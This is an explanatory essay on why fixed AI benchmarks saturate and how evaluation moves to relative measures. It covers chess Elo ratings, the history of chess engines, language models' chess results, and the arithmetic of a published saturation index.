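# Why Fixed Benchmarks Saturate and How a Metric Is Replaced Once a System Exceeds It, with Chess as the Standard Case

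## Benchmarks, proxies and chess ratings

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use benchmarks to compare systems with one another and with people. For most of the field's history, people wrote the tasks and supplied the answers, which they could do because they were better at the tasks than the machines were. This fails when a system becomes better than whoever wrote the test. If the two then disagree about an answer, the test's writer may well be wrong. If several systems give the expected answer almost every time, their scores no longer show which of them is strongest.

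Measuring a system in that position is now a common problem. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 tests of language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. Nearly half were saturated, which roughly means that the best models had bunched together near the top score. Chess met the problem much earlier, because its programs have been superhuman, meaning better than the best people, for around two decades. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) explain in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* that anyone can see which program won a game, but people cannot determine whether a given move by a superhuman program was right. Over time, chess measurement has largely moved from marking moves to counting results.

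### The chess required

Two players, White and Black, take turns moving. A player wins by checkmate, an attack on the enemy king from which it has no escape, or when the opponent resigns or runs out of time. A game that neither side wins is a draw. This can happen because the players agree to stop, the same position keeps recurring, or too few pieces remain to force mate. The rating rules of FIDE, the international chess federation, count a win as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0 (FIDE, 2023). Four wins, five draws and one loss make 6.5 points out of ten, a score of 65%.

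A chess engine is a program that evaluates chess positions and chooses moves. According to the documentation of Stockfish, a free engine and one of the strongest, the program tries each of its own moves, then each reply, then each answer to that reply, and scores the position at the end of every line. It picks the move that gives it the best score against the opponent's best play. White has 20 possible first moves and most later positions offer more, so even at millions of positions per second, a complete search gets only eight or ten half-moves deep (a half-move is one turn by one player). Stockfish searches far deeper by dropping most moves early. At a depth of 50, version 15.1 followed up about 1.5 moves per turn on average. As a result, it sometimes misses a short checkmate that a complete search would have found. Its chosen move is a very good estimate of the best move but isn't proven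 to be the best, which matters when an engine supplies the answers to a test.

A position's evaluation is a number measured in pawns, the weakest piece. An evaluation of +1.0 used to mean an advantage worth one extra pawn, but Stockfish's developers have since redefined it to mean that the side ahead has a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. An evaluation of 0.0 means equal chances and an almost certain draw. The developers fitted this scale to fast games that Stockfish played against itself, so it describes play between equals at that speed. A player may well win from a negative evaluation against a weak opponent.

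### A test made of chess positions

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) is a simple but complete example of a benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, made it for general AI models, which play chess far worse than engines do. A weakened version of the engine Stockfish played out games from random openings. Full-strength Stockfish then searched those games for positions with a single best move that the weakened version had missed, and a filter removed those where that move was an obvious capture. This produced 100 positions, each given to the model as a line of text. The model submits a move and earns credit only if it exactly matches the best move.

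Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, define a benchmark as a dataset paired with a scoring metric. Here the dataset is the 100 positions and the metric is the percentage of matching moves. The answer key, the stored answers against which Epoch AI marks the test, is the list of 100 moves that Stockfish judged best. (Epoch AI acknowledged in October 2026 that its records do not show which version of Stockfish it had used.)

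A test's ceiling is the highest score it can give, or in practice the highest score possible given its errors. The nominal ceiling of this test is 100%. But if Stockfish misjudged three of the positions, a player who always found the best move would score 97%, and only a program that repeated Stockfish's mistakes could score higher. Models have not yet reached the scores at which such errors would decide the ranking, but they are getting closer. No leading model reached 40% when Epoch AI published the puzzles in December 2025. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 64%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

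Discriminative power is a test's ability to show a real difference between two systems rather than chance variation. Epoch AI's trial with human players shows how a test can lack it. Five people each attempted 20 of the puzzles, and the two best both solved 15, although their US Chess Federation ratings were far apart, at 2400 and 2035. With only 20 puzzles, chance alone shifts a score of 15 by about two puzzles either way. A longer test would reduce the effect of chance, but it would not help if the puzzles were so easy that both players solved them all, or so hard that neither solved any. Cohn, in *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems*, describes a 2016 contest in working out what pronouns refer to, where no system did well enough in the first round to reach the second.

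A proxy is something testers measure in place of the ability they care about. The share of puzzles solved is a proxy for chess strength. For Epoch AI, chess strength is in turn a proxy for spatial reasoning and planning. The organisation considers chess to have little wider significance, but values the puzzles because solving them plausibly draws on those abilities.

Each substitution raises a question of validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The puzzles have limited validity as a test of playing strength because the solver knows that exactly one best move exists, which a player isn't told during a game. Outside chess the mismatch can be larger. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. The ranking on one widely reported test of social bias was closer to the rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias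 tests, which suggests that it may measure reasoning instead. Among tests of capability, rankings agreed about as well between tests of different abilities as between tests of the same ability. A benchmark can thus be far from saturated and separate models clearly, yet not measure the ability it is said to measure.

### Elo ratings

Games yield a different sort of number. An Elo rating is a number inferred from game results, such that rating differences predict expected scores. Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physics professor and chess master, devised the system for the US Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960; FIDE followed in 1970. If *d* is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the usual formula is

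expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

The expected score is the average number of points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. An expected score of 0.75 may therefore mean three wins for every loss, or equal numbers of wins and draws with no losses.

For a gap of 191 rating points, the exponent is −191/400, or −0.4775. Ten to that power is about 0.333, so the expected score is 1/1.333, or 0.75. For 382 points, the exponent is −0.955, the power is about 0.111, and the expected score is 1/1.111, or 0.90. The first 191 points raise the expected score by 0.25, from 0.50 for equal players, and the next 191 raise it by only 0.15. At a gap of 191, the stronger player is expected to score 3 game points for every 1 the weaker player scores, rising to 9 at 382 and 27 at 573. Each further 191 points triples this ratio, but the expected score rises by less each time because it cannot exceed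 1.

| Rating gap | Ratio of points | Expected score, formula | Expected score, FIDE's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 12 | 1.07 to 1 | 51.7% | 52% |
| 191 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 382 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 91% |
| 573 | 27 to 1 | 96.4% | 98% |

The last column differs slightly because FIDE still uses the table that Elo computed from the normal distribution. FIDE also converts scores to rating differences, assigning 193 points to a score of 75% and 366 to a score of 90%. No finite difference corresponds to a score of 100%, so we can't tell from the score how much stronger a player who wins every game is. FIDE calls this difference indeterminate and enters 800 by convention.

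The 12-point row corresponds to the current gap at the top of human chess. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) lists Magnus Carlsen at 2804 in December, with Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura 12 points behind. Over a hundred games against either of them, the formula predicts about 52 points for Carlsen and 48 for his opponent. After each game, FIDE subtracts the expected score from the actual one and multiplies the difference by a factor, which is 10 for players who have reached 2400. Carlsen would gain 4.8 points by beating Caruana, lose 5.2 by losing to him and lose 0.2 by drawing. A player who keeps scoring above the prediction gains rating points until the prediction matches his results.

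In Epoch AI's human trial, two players rated 2400 and 2035 tied on the puzzles. By the same arithmetic, the 365-point gap gives the higher-rated player an expected score of about 89% in games against the other. The tie may be due to the small samples, or the puzzles may be a poor proxy for playing strength. Twenty puzzles per player are too few to tell which.

Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) notes that predictions depend only on these differences, and it shifts all ratings to sum to zero without any loss. FIDE's rules also describe the scale as arbitrary. If FIDE added 1,000 points to every player's rating, every forecast would stay the same. Turning differences into ratings requires fixing at least one player's rating as an anchor, and ratings from lists with different anchors and different players are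 not comparable.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to choose chess moves without searching ahead. It reached a rating of 2895 against people in blitz, or very fast games, on the website Lichess. That is higher than Carlsen's 2804, but it does not mean the network is the stronger player, because the two ratings come from different pools of opponents and different speeds of play.

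### Absolute and relative measures

Ruoss and colleagues also tested their network on chess puzzles. The share of a fixed set of puzzles that a system solves is an absolute measure, because it doesn't depend on who else takes the test, whereas the Lichess rating is a relative measure based on results against opponents. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, calls these two approaches problem benchmarks and peer confrontation, and adds a third, human discrimination, in which people judge a system's behaviour.

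François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) credits benchmarks with much of AI's progress because a fixed test is reproducible, identical for everyone and inexpensive to rerun. Such an absolute measure also shows whether the winner is any good, which a ranking does not. Cohn reports the computer scientist Stuart Shieber's rule that winning a prize should require meeting an absolute criterion, not just beating the other entrants. In August 2025, Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* introduced Game Arena, a platform where general AI models play one another at chess, with more than a hundred matches between each pair. Google conceded in the announcement that Stockfish would beat every one of them, so a model could finish first and still play badly by the standards of chess engines.

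A relative measure needs no answer key. The rules of chess settle who won, so nobody needs to play better than the contestants to score them. Google observes that the task also becomes harder as the opponent improves. Balduzzi and colleagues hold that when agents train far beyond human performance by playing themselves, researchers can only really evaluate them against each other. This strong claim is most persuasive for games with clear winners. But pools of opponents introduce errors of their own, and two players who always draw have equal ratings even if they differ in other ways.

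Comparing solutions can also recover information from a fixed test after its scores stop being useful. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether solutions to easy questions can predict how well 16 newer models do on harder ones. It uses only correct solutions, so the marks carry no information. One method had a language model compare solutions in pairs. Its prediction error was about a fifth of the error from assuming that each new model matched the average of earlier ones. Grading each solution separately on an absolute scale did not significantly beat that assumption. But the advantage of comparison disappeared in mathematics and science in four of the ten half-year periods checked, and comparisons calibrated on models from late 2024 underrated the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

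## How chess programs overtook people, and what that showed

For most of the history of computer chess, the main goal was to beat the world champion. In 1957 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be champion within ten years (Chessprogramming wiki, *Herbert Simon*). It took forty years for a program to beat the champion in a match. Programs have since become far stronger than any human player, and their methods have changed most in how they judge a position.

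### Search with hand-written evaluation

The first complete chess program appeared around 1957 and played at about the level of a human beginner, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). That estimate relies on a rating of 800 from a diagram in a 1999 book, which apparently gives no source for it. Programs in the following decades searched in the same basic way as Stockfish, but they scored positions with a formula that programmers wrote by hand. The formula gave a set number of points for each piece, plus small bonuses or penalties for things like an exposed king.

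The number of possible lines makes a full search difficult. In *AI as Sport* (1997), John McCarthy puts the number of moves in a chess position at about 40, so a full search of eight half-moves would cover 40⁸, or about 6.6 trillion, positions. Alpha–beta pruning avoids most of this work without changing the result. Suppose the program has found a move that guarantees an evaluation of +0.3, and the first reply it examines to a second move leads to −1.0. The opponent can choose that reply, so the second move is worth at most −1.0, and the program can skip the other replies to it. If the program always tried the best moves first, a search of eight half-moves would cover about 5.1 million positions. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell invented this method, and McCarthy and others found it independently.

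Early programs also used forward pruning, the riskier practice of discarding moves that merely look bad. Programmers largely gave it up around 1969, which made their programs play better. In 1980 a machine named Belle won the world computer championship, and its success suggested that searching deeper more than made up for having less chess knowledge built in. Many AI researchers had expected the opposite. Programs first beat grandmasters, holders of the highest title in chess, in 1988. A year later Deep Thought won all four games against David Levy, a master who had challenged programmers to beat him for two decades. But Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat Deep Thought easily.

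IBM's Deep Blue, the successor to Deep Thought, moved much of the search into special hardware. A conventional supercomputer searched the first part of each line and passed the resulting positions to hundreds of purpose-built chips. Each chip could generate moves, search the last few half-moves and evaluate the outcome. Together the chips examined about 200 million positions per second. People still chose which features of a position should count in the evaluation, but circuits now computed it. Kasparov won the first match 4–2 in 1996 and lost the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997.

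### Learned evaluation

AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017, used a neural network instead of a hand-written evaluation. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a prediction of the result. A search uses both to decide which lines to explore further. AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, and its network's outputs were random at first. It then played 44 million games against itself in training. After each game, training adjusted the network so that its move probabilities came closer to the choices the search had made, and its predictions closer to the actual result. As the network improved, the search became stronger and produced better games to learn from.

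*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million, 875 times as many. AlphaZero still won 28 of their 100 games and drew the other 72, for a score of 64%, or a lead of about 100 rating points. Critics objected that the conditions had handicapped Stockfish. In a thousand-game match that DeepMind published a year later, under conditions closer to a tournament's, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

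Stockfish's developers then adopted learned evaluation while keeping their own fast search. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes the same shift across traditional engines. Since 2020 Stockfish has used a small neural network trained on positions that engines had already scored by searching. A move changes only a few squares, so the program updates only the affected part of the network's first layer. An ordinary processor can therefore evaluate millions of positions per second.

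### 1997 or 2006

The world champion is an appealing benchmark because everyone understands what a win against him means. But he is one person whose form varies from week to week, and he won't play hundreds of games against a machine.

Deep Blue scored 3½ of the 6 points in the rematch, or 58%. By the Elo formula, that corresponds to a lead of about 58 points, but six games are far too few to establish one. If two equally strong players draw half their games and each win a quarter, each game is like two tosses of a fair coin, with half a point for each head. A particular player then has a 39% chance of scoring at least 3½, which takes seven or more heads in twelve tosses. If the coin is weighted to represent a player rated 100 points lower, that player still wins the match about one time in ten. Kasparov scored 6½ points out of 12 across both matches, although IBM had strengthened the machine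 between them.

For this reason AI Impacts uses the ratings of the Swedish Chess Computer Association rather than treating the match as proof that Deep Blue was the better player. It concludes that programs overtook people in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 had a rating of 2902. The highest human rating on record then was Kasparov's 2851, and Magnus Carlsen's later record of 2882 is also below Rybka's rating.

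A rating draws on many more games than one match, so chance affects it less. But the Swedish ratings come mainly from games between programs, and comparing them with Kasparov's rating is valid only if the Swedish and human scales line up. An error of 51 points would erase Rybka's lead over Kasparov. However, the best program on the Swedish list rose from 2902 in 2006 to 3558 in July 2020, about 47 points a year, so at that pace even an error of 100 points would move the date when programs passed him by only roughly two years.

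In 1997 a program beat the best human player in a formal match for the first time. By about 2006 the best program could be expected to outscore any person over a long series of games, which is closer to what "superhuman" usually means. In a stricter sense, the word means that no person has a realistic chance. If the rating scales for programs and people match, the 2020 rating of 3558 implies an expected score of 98% against Carlsen at his peak. Kasparov wrote in *Science* in 2018 that the period of real competition between people and machines had ended soon after his defeat, and that a chess app on a phone could now be stronger than Deep Blue.

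None of these senses includes the amount of computation used. In 1997 McCarthy complained that machines needed many millions of times as much computing as human players to play at championship level, and he proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation, such as one second per move on a standard machine. A program that is superhuman without such a limit could lose under it. The gap in computing has narrowed since then. The chess network that Bhaskar and colleagues build on plays at a nearly superhuman level without searching ahead.

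The human champion also stopped being useful for comparing programs. By the rating formula, a program rated 3200 would average 5.3 points in a six-game match against a champion rated 2850, and a program rated 3500 would average 5.9. Chance would easily hide that difference, so testers had to match programs against each other. The human standard has also moved, because top players study with engines. AI Impacts thinks the human record is probably higher than it would have been without them.

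### Checkers and Go

In checkers, the program Chinook won the world title for matches between people and machines in 1994, when the champion Marion Tinsley withdrew through illness after six draws. Its developers, Schaeffer and colleagues, solved the game in 2007 (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026, *Schedule, Rank, Profile*), which no one has done for chess. With best play on both sides, checkers ends in a draw. A program that has this solution cannot lose from the starting position, however strong its opponent.

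Go took longer and needed a different method. A player has up to 361 possible moves on the full board, so searching every sequence of moves quickly becomes hopeless. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody could write a good evaluation formula either. In *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, McCarthy (1989) guessed that the best Go program was twenty levels behind the human champion and that chess programs were only three levels behind. DeepMind's AlphaGo closed the gap by learning, at first from records of human games and in later versions entirely from self-play. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in 2016 and the top-ranked Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017. People have since found ways to defeat superhuman Go programs.

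Programs overtook people in checkers as they did in chess, through search and hand-written evaluation, but that approach never produced a champion in Go. How soon programs overtake people therefore depends heavily on the method available. AlphaGo's victory in Go came nineteen years after Deep Blue's in chess, even though both games have simple rules, complete information and a clear winner.

### Chess as a proxy for intelligence

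Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw wrote in 1958 that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. The idea lasted. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's developers, believed that chess was a good measure of how effective AI was, according to the encyclopedia article *Deep Blue (chess computer)*. For people who thought this way, chess was a proxy for intelligence in general. The argument can be set out in steps:

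1. The best human players win by thinking: they plan, weigh up positions and learn from experience.
2. A machine could reach their level only by thinking in a similar way.
3. Thinking of that kind is general, so a machine capable of it could also solve problems that have nothing to do with chess.
4. A machine that plays chess like a world champion would therefore be generally intelligent.

Deep Blue refuted the claim that only human-like thinking leads to championship play. It reached that level using a very fast search and an evaluation that applied only to chess. McDermott (1997) points out in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* that Deep Blue could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up, or hold a conversation about the game it had just won.

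McDermott, a computer scientist, had told his students a year earlier that machines would need many more years to challenge the best players. He accepts that Deep Blue was not intelligent, but rejects the most popular reason, that it only searched "blindly" and understood nothing. He argues that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent. A grandmaster may unconsciously compare a position with 10,000 others he has studied. If a computer did the same, we would see it laboriously checking all 10,000 and call that blind as well.

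This is a good objection, and it affects how the argument fails. If Deep Blue's search counts as a kind of thinking, then championship chess may require thinking after all. But that thinking need not be general, because Deep Blue's was useless for anything else. The argument looked sound only as long as the meaning of "thinking" could change from one step to the next.

McCarthy had a more modest hope for chess, that it would be a convenient way to study how intelligence works without being the same thing as intelligence. He called it the *Drosophila* of AI, a phrase he credited to the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it breeds in two weeks and thousands fit in a bottle. By 1989 he thought chess had failed even in this role, because the field was dominated by sportsmen and makers of chess machines, who had little reason to publish how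 their programs worked. Comparing computer chess to genetics in 1997, he wrote that if geneticists had concentrated since 1910 on breeding fruit flies for racing, "we would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

In 1974 Hans Berliner published an endgame position meant to show that a program needs an overall plan. Fifteen years later John McCarthy asked entrants in the world computer championship to try a position from that work. Every program solved it by brute force within twenty seconds. A person solves it by seeing that the white king can walk around the pawns and capture one of them, which takes at most ten moves. If the king starts further away, the walk takes fourteen, but the plan is no harder to find. A grader who saw only the answers would score the person and the programs the same, although the programs formed no plan.

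In *AI as Sport*, McCarthy lists the human abilities that he thought chess programmers had neglected for the sake of winning. People look only at promising moves, and they reject a move because a similar one failed in a similar position. They also divide the board into regions, think about each separately and then consider how they interact. He expected AI to need all these abilities for problems harder than chess. As an example, he imagined chess on a board 8 squares by 32, where people would play almost as well as on a normal board but the programs of the time could not search deeply.

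His complaint has only partly held up. Competition brought selective search back, and today's Stockfish discards most moves early. He also wrote that dividing up the board was absolutely necessary in Go and that nobody knew how to make computers do it well. AlphaGo won without any hand-built procedure for this, though its networks may have learned something equivalent. Still, he was right that winning at chess did not require general methods and that tournaments did not reward people for looking for them. The *IJCAI 1991 Panel* (1991), a discussion at a leading AI conference, had already reported that AI researchers showed little appreciation for computer chess, partly because brute force worked so well that there seemed no reason to try anything else.

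Defenders of chess reply that it taught lasting lessons about search and learning. Alpha–beta pruning applies to any two-player game like chess. Belle and Deep Blue showed how far extra computation could replace expert knowledge. AlphaZero used one algorithm and one network design for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). *Learning to Play* credits it as the first program to be both general and strong. Kasparov took AlphaZero as evidence that chess was still a laboratory for studying thought. Bhaskar and colleagues have since adapted AlphaZero's training cycle to text. Their language model writes an explanation of a position, improves it by analysing the positions after its candidate moves, and trains on the improved explanation.

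The reply is convincing but incomplete, because much of the credit belongs to Go. AlphaZero's learning method came out of the work on AlphaGo, which DeepMind started because the methods that had worked in chess failed in Go. AlphaZero's generality also has narrow limits. It needs exact rules and millions of practice games, and it trains a separate network for each game.

### Language models at the chessboard

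Unlike Deep Blue, general language models can discuss a game at length, write code and answer questions on almost any subject, but until recently they played chess badly. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) set several of the best reasoning models against Dragon 1, an engine with adjustable strength. The strongest, OpenAI's o3 on its low reasoning setting, had a rating of about 758, which the paper describes as slightly above average and far below master level.

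Results from the autumn of 2026 look much better. Bhaskar and colleagues had each model play 32 games against eight engines and estimated its rating on the Lichess scale. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071. The median grandmaster is rated 2730 on that scale, and the median FIDE Master, a title two levels lower, is rated 2470. With so few games, chance could account for much of the gap between the two models.

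Plomecka and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle, rated 39 models by their games against one another in Game Arena. They set the weakest model's rating to zero, so the ratings can't be compared directly with human ratings, but three of the models appear in both studies.

| Model | Rating in Game Arena | Rating on the Lichess scale |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1648 | – |
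| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1315 | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1134 | 2071 |
| o3 | 931 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 701 | 1822 |

The three shared models rank in the same order, though the gaps between them are smaller on the Lichess scale. Extrapolating from them puts Gemini 4 Carbon, the strongest of the 39, at very roughly 2400 to 2550, about the level of a FIDE Master or slightly better. That is a guess from three points, and the studies ran the models differently. Gemini 4 Carbon is still far below the engines.

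The same comparison would place o3 at about 1950, while *LLM CHESS* gave it 758. The gap of about 1,200 points comes from differences between the studies, not from improvement in the model. They used different scales and opponents, and *LLM CHESS* ran o3 on a low reasoning setting, whereas in Game Arena it produced nearly 20,000 tokens (word fragments) per turn. Much of the apparent progress from 758 to 2201 is therefore due to differences in measurement. Progress measured within Game Arena is more reliable, because all the models played in one pool. In that pool, Gemini 4 Carbon leads o3 by 717 points, which corresponds to an expected score of 98% against it.

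Language models play chess much better when they are trained on it. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports an estimated rating of 2630 for a language model trained on chess data. Bhaskar and colleagues connected a small language model to an existing chess network and reached 2697, nearly the level of the median grandmaster. Both are specialist systems, so their ratings are weak evidence of what general models can do.

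The Game Arena results give some reason to doubt that chess is a better proxy for intelligence in a general model than in an engine, even though a general model has to play chess with abilities it also uses elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 have similar overall ratings across the ten games, but their relative strength at chess does not predict their relative strength at checkers, which is played on the same board. GPT-5.6 Sol leads by 442 points at chess, for an expected score of 93%, while Claude Opus 5 leads by 284 at checkers, for an expected score of 84%.

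## When a benchmark counts as saturated

A match against the human champion no longer separates the best chess programs, and Akhtar and colleagues define the corresponding condition for AI benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when two conditions hold:

1. The best models' scores are so close that the differences could be due to chance.
2. Those scores are near the benchmark's ceiling.

If only the first condition holds, the benchmark is stagnant. Both conditions concern the best models at a given time, by default the top five, so a saturated benchmark may still separate strong models from weak ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in language-model evaluation, accepts that such a test can serve as a coarse filter.

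A plateau in the best score on a benchmark doesn't show why the score stopped rising. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, give three reasons why the record may stop rising: the technology has stopped improving, researchers have lost interest, or scores have reached the ceiling. They sorted 1,079 score histories from language and vision benchmarks by shape. In 460 the record rose fairly steadily, in 378 it flattened out, and in 241 it stayed flat for a while and then jumped, so many plateaus were temporary.

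### Three cases

If the five best models all score 40% on a test whose answer key is correct, the test is stagnant. The models may share a weakness, or the tasks may be too crude to distinguish them, but a better model could still score 60% or 90%. Akhtar and colleagues cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as a test on which scores stagnated until a breakthrough.

Now suppose the five models all score 97% because 3% of the answer key is wrong. As with the misjudged chess puzzles, 97% is then the practical ceiling, so the test is saturated. It would not count as saturated under a rule that required a score of 99%. Akhtar and colleagues avoid such rules and infer the ceiling from the scores that models reach.

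In the third case, people average 80% on a test of 10,000 questions, and the five best models score between 85% and 95%. The test is neither saturated nor stagnant, because the best model answers 1,000 more questions correctly than the fifth, even though all five score above the human average. Similarly, chess programs rated 3200 and 3500 are both far beyond any person, yet the stronger would be expected to score about 85% in a long match. Akhtar and colleagues leave human performance out of their definition because a test can still separate models that all outperform people, and because reliable human scores are often unavailable.

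Saturation also differs from mastery of the task. In the second case, the models may have answered every sound question correctly. But a model could reach 97% by missing some sound questions and matching the answer key by chance on some faulty ones. To find out which is true, someone has to check the questions.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave the questions from 15 older benchmarks to several models, inspected every question that at least one model got wrong, and removed or corrected the faulty ones. From one of these benchmarks, GSM8K, a test of school maths problems on which leading models scored about 95%, they sampled 300 questions and removed 26. On most of the 15 benchmarks, more than half of the apparent failures came from faulty questions or answers. But on most of the cleaned tests, no model available in January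 2025 answered every question correctly. For example, most of the models failed a question that described someone stirring coffee with a pen and asked whether the pen or the coffee got full of ink.

### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues turn their definition into a number between 0 and 1, calculated from the best score, the fifth-best score and the number of questions. Suppose these are 0.93, 0.90 and 10,000.

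The calculation starts with the standard error of each score, which is roughly how much the score would typically vary if the test had used other questions of the same kind. For a score *s* on *n* questions, the usual formula is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). Akhtar and colleagues replace *n* with a smaller effective size, *n*^0.5, so 10,000 questions count as 100:

standard error = √(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*^0.5)

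The standard error is √(0.93 × 0.07/100), or 0.0255, for the best model and √(0.90 × 0.10/100), or 0.0300, for the fifth. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squares of these two values, or 0.0394.

The next step divides the gap between the two scores by this error to give the normalised range, *R*. Here *R* is 0.03/0.0394, or 0.76, so the gap is about three-quarters of the estimated noise. The index is then

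*S* = exp(−*R*²)

which gives exp(−0.58), or 0.56. If the best and fifth-best models tie, *R* is 0 and *S* is 1. As the gap grows relative to the noise, *S* falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues divide the scale into five bins: very low (below 0.01), low (up to 0.3), moderate (up to 0.7), high (up to 0.9) and very high. The example is moderate. They count a benchmark as saturated if *S* is at least 0.7, which means that the gap is at most 0.6 times the estimated noise. The formula suits averages over a fixed set of questions, and Elo ratings would need a different estimate of noise.

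The index measures only the first condition in the definition. Akhtar and colleagues use the highest observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the best model is at the ceiling by construction. Five models tied at 40% therefore get an *S* of 1, the same as five models tied at 97%. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that *S* can be high even when scores are low. One of their examples is LiveBench, a mixed test with regularly updated questions, which has an *S* of 0.99 although the top scores are only about 79%. They interpret this as stagnation.

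In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) applied the index to several kinds of task. The maths tests with high values all had near-perfect top scores. Most of the writing tests also had high values, but their top scores were well below the maximum. Majumdar suggests that writing tests have lower ceilings because a prompt doesn't specify what a particular reader will like. If that is right, these tests are saturated, but *S* would have the same value if the models merely shared a weakness and the tests were stagnant.

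*Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by scoring discrimination and remaining headroom separately. It uses developers' published results for 117 models on 158 benchmarks. ZeroBench, a very hard visual test, scores 0.52 for discrimination and 0.87 for headroom. Tau2-bench-Telecom, which tests customer-service agents, scores 0.90 for discrimination and 0.11 for headroom, so it spreads models widely but leaves them little room to improve. However, the discrimination score covers all the models, including weak ones, so a high value doesn't show that the top five differ.

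### What the exponent does

The result of the worked example depends heavily on the exponent of 0.5, which gives moderate saturation. With the full 10,000 questions, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.0039, *R* rises to 7.6 and *S* is practically zero, so the same two scores indicate very low saturation. With an exponent of 0, which removes the effect of test size, *S* is 0.99, indicating very high saturation.

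The full number of questions is the right one to use by ordinary statistics. The better model answered 300 more questions correctly, and chance would almost never produce a gap that large between equal models. Akhtar and colleagues chose 0.5 as a compromise because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. They were concerned that using the full number would give the largest benchmarks tiny standard errors and artificially low saturation.

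This is partly reasonable, because differences in prompts and settings between leaderboard entries also shift scores, and adding questions does not remove that kind of error. But the exponent does not estimate the size of these errors.

A more principled reason to count fewer questions than a test contains is that some questions are not independent. Miller (2024) points out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that a model that misreads a passage may get several questions about it wrong. Allowing for this made the standard error about three times as large on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions. That is equivalent to having about 1,030 independent questions, compared with 98 under the square-root rule.

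Comparing models question by question usually reduces the noise instead. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so much of the luck in which questions are chosen affects them equally. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates this with HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of the problems, the smallest difference detectable from overall scores is about 11 percentage points. Comparing results problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and averaging over repeated attempts as well reduces it to between 2 and 4. With the effective size used in the index, the threshold would be about 39 points. Researchers who have the individual answers may therefore still be able to tell models apart on some benchmarks that look saturated on a leaderboard.

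The table shows five examples that Akhtar and colleagues work through. The last column repeats their calculation with the full number of questions. MATH-500 contains competition maths problems, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of very hard academic questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth, in points | *S* as published | *S* with full *n* |
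|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

The bins would not work with the full number of questions either. The first and fifth models on MATH-500 are only five questions apart, well within chance, but the benchmark's *S* of 0.14 would count as low saturation. A conventional test at the 95% level requires *R* to exceed 1.96, where *S* is only 0.02. With the full number, *R* is 0.6 for LiveBench, 1.4 for MATH-500 and 2.9 for LiveCodeBench. The 1.96 threshold is somewhat lenient, since the best and worst of five equally good models will usually differ by chance. But LiveCodeBench and the two benchmarks below it in the table also pass the stricter threshold of about 2.7 that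 allows for this. LiveCodeBench therefore appears to separate its top models, although the published index classifies it as saturated.

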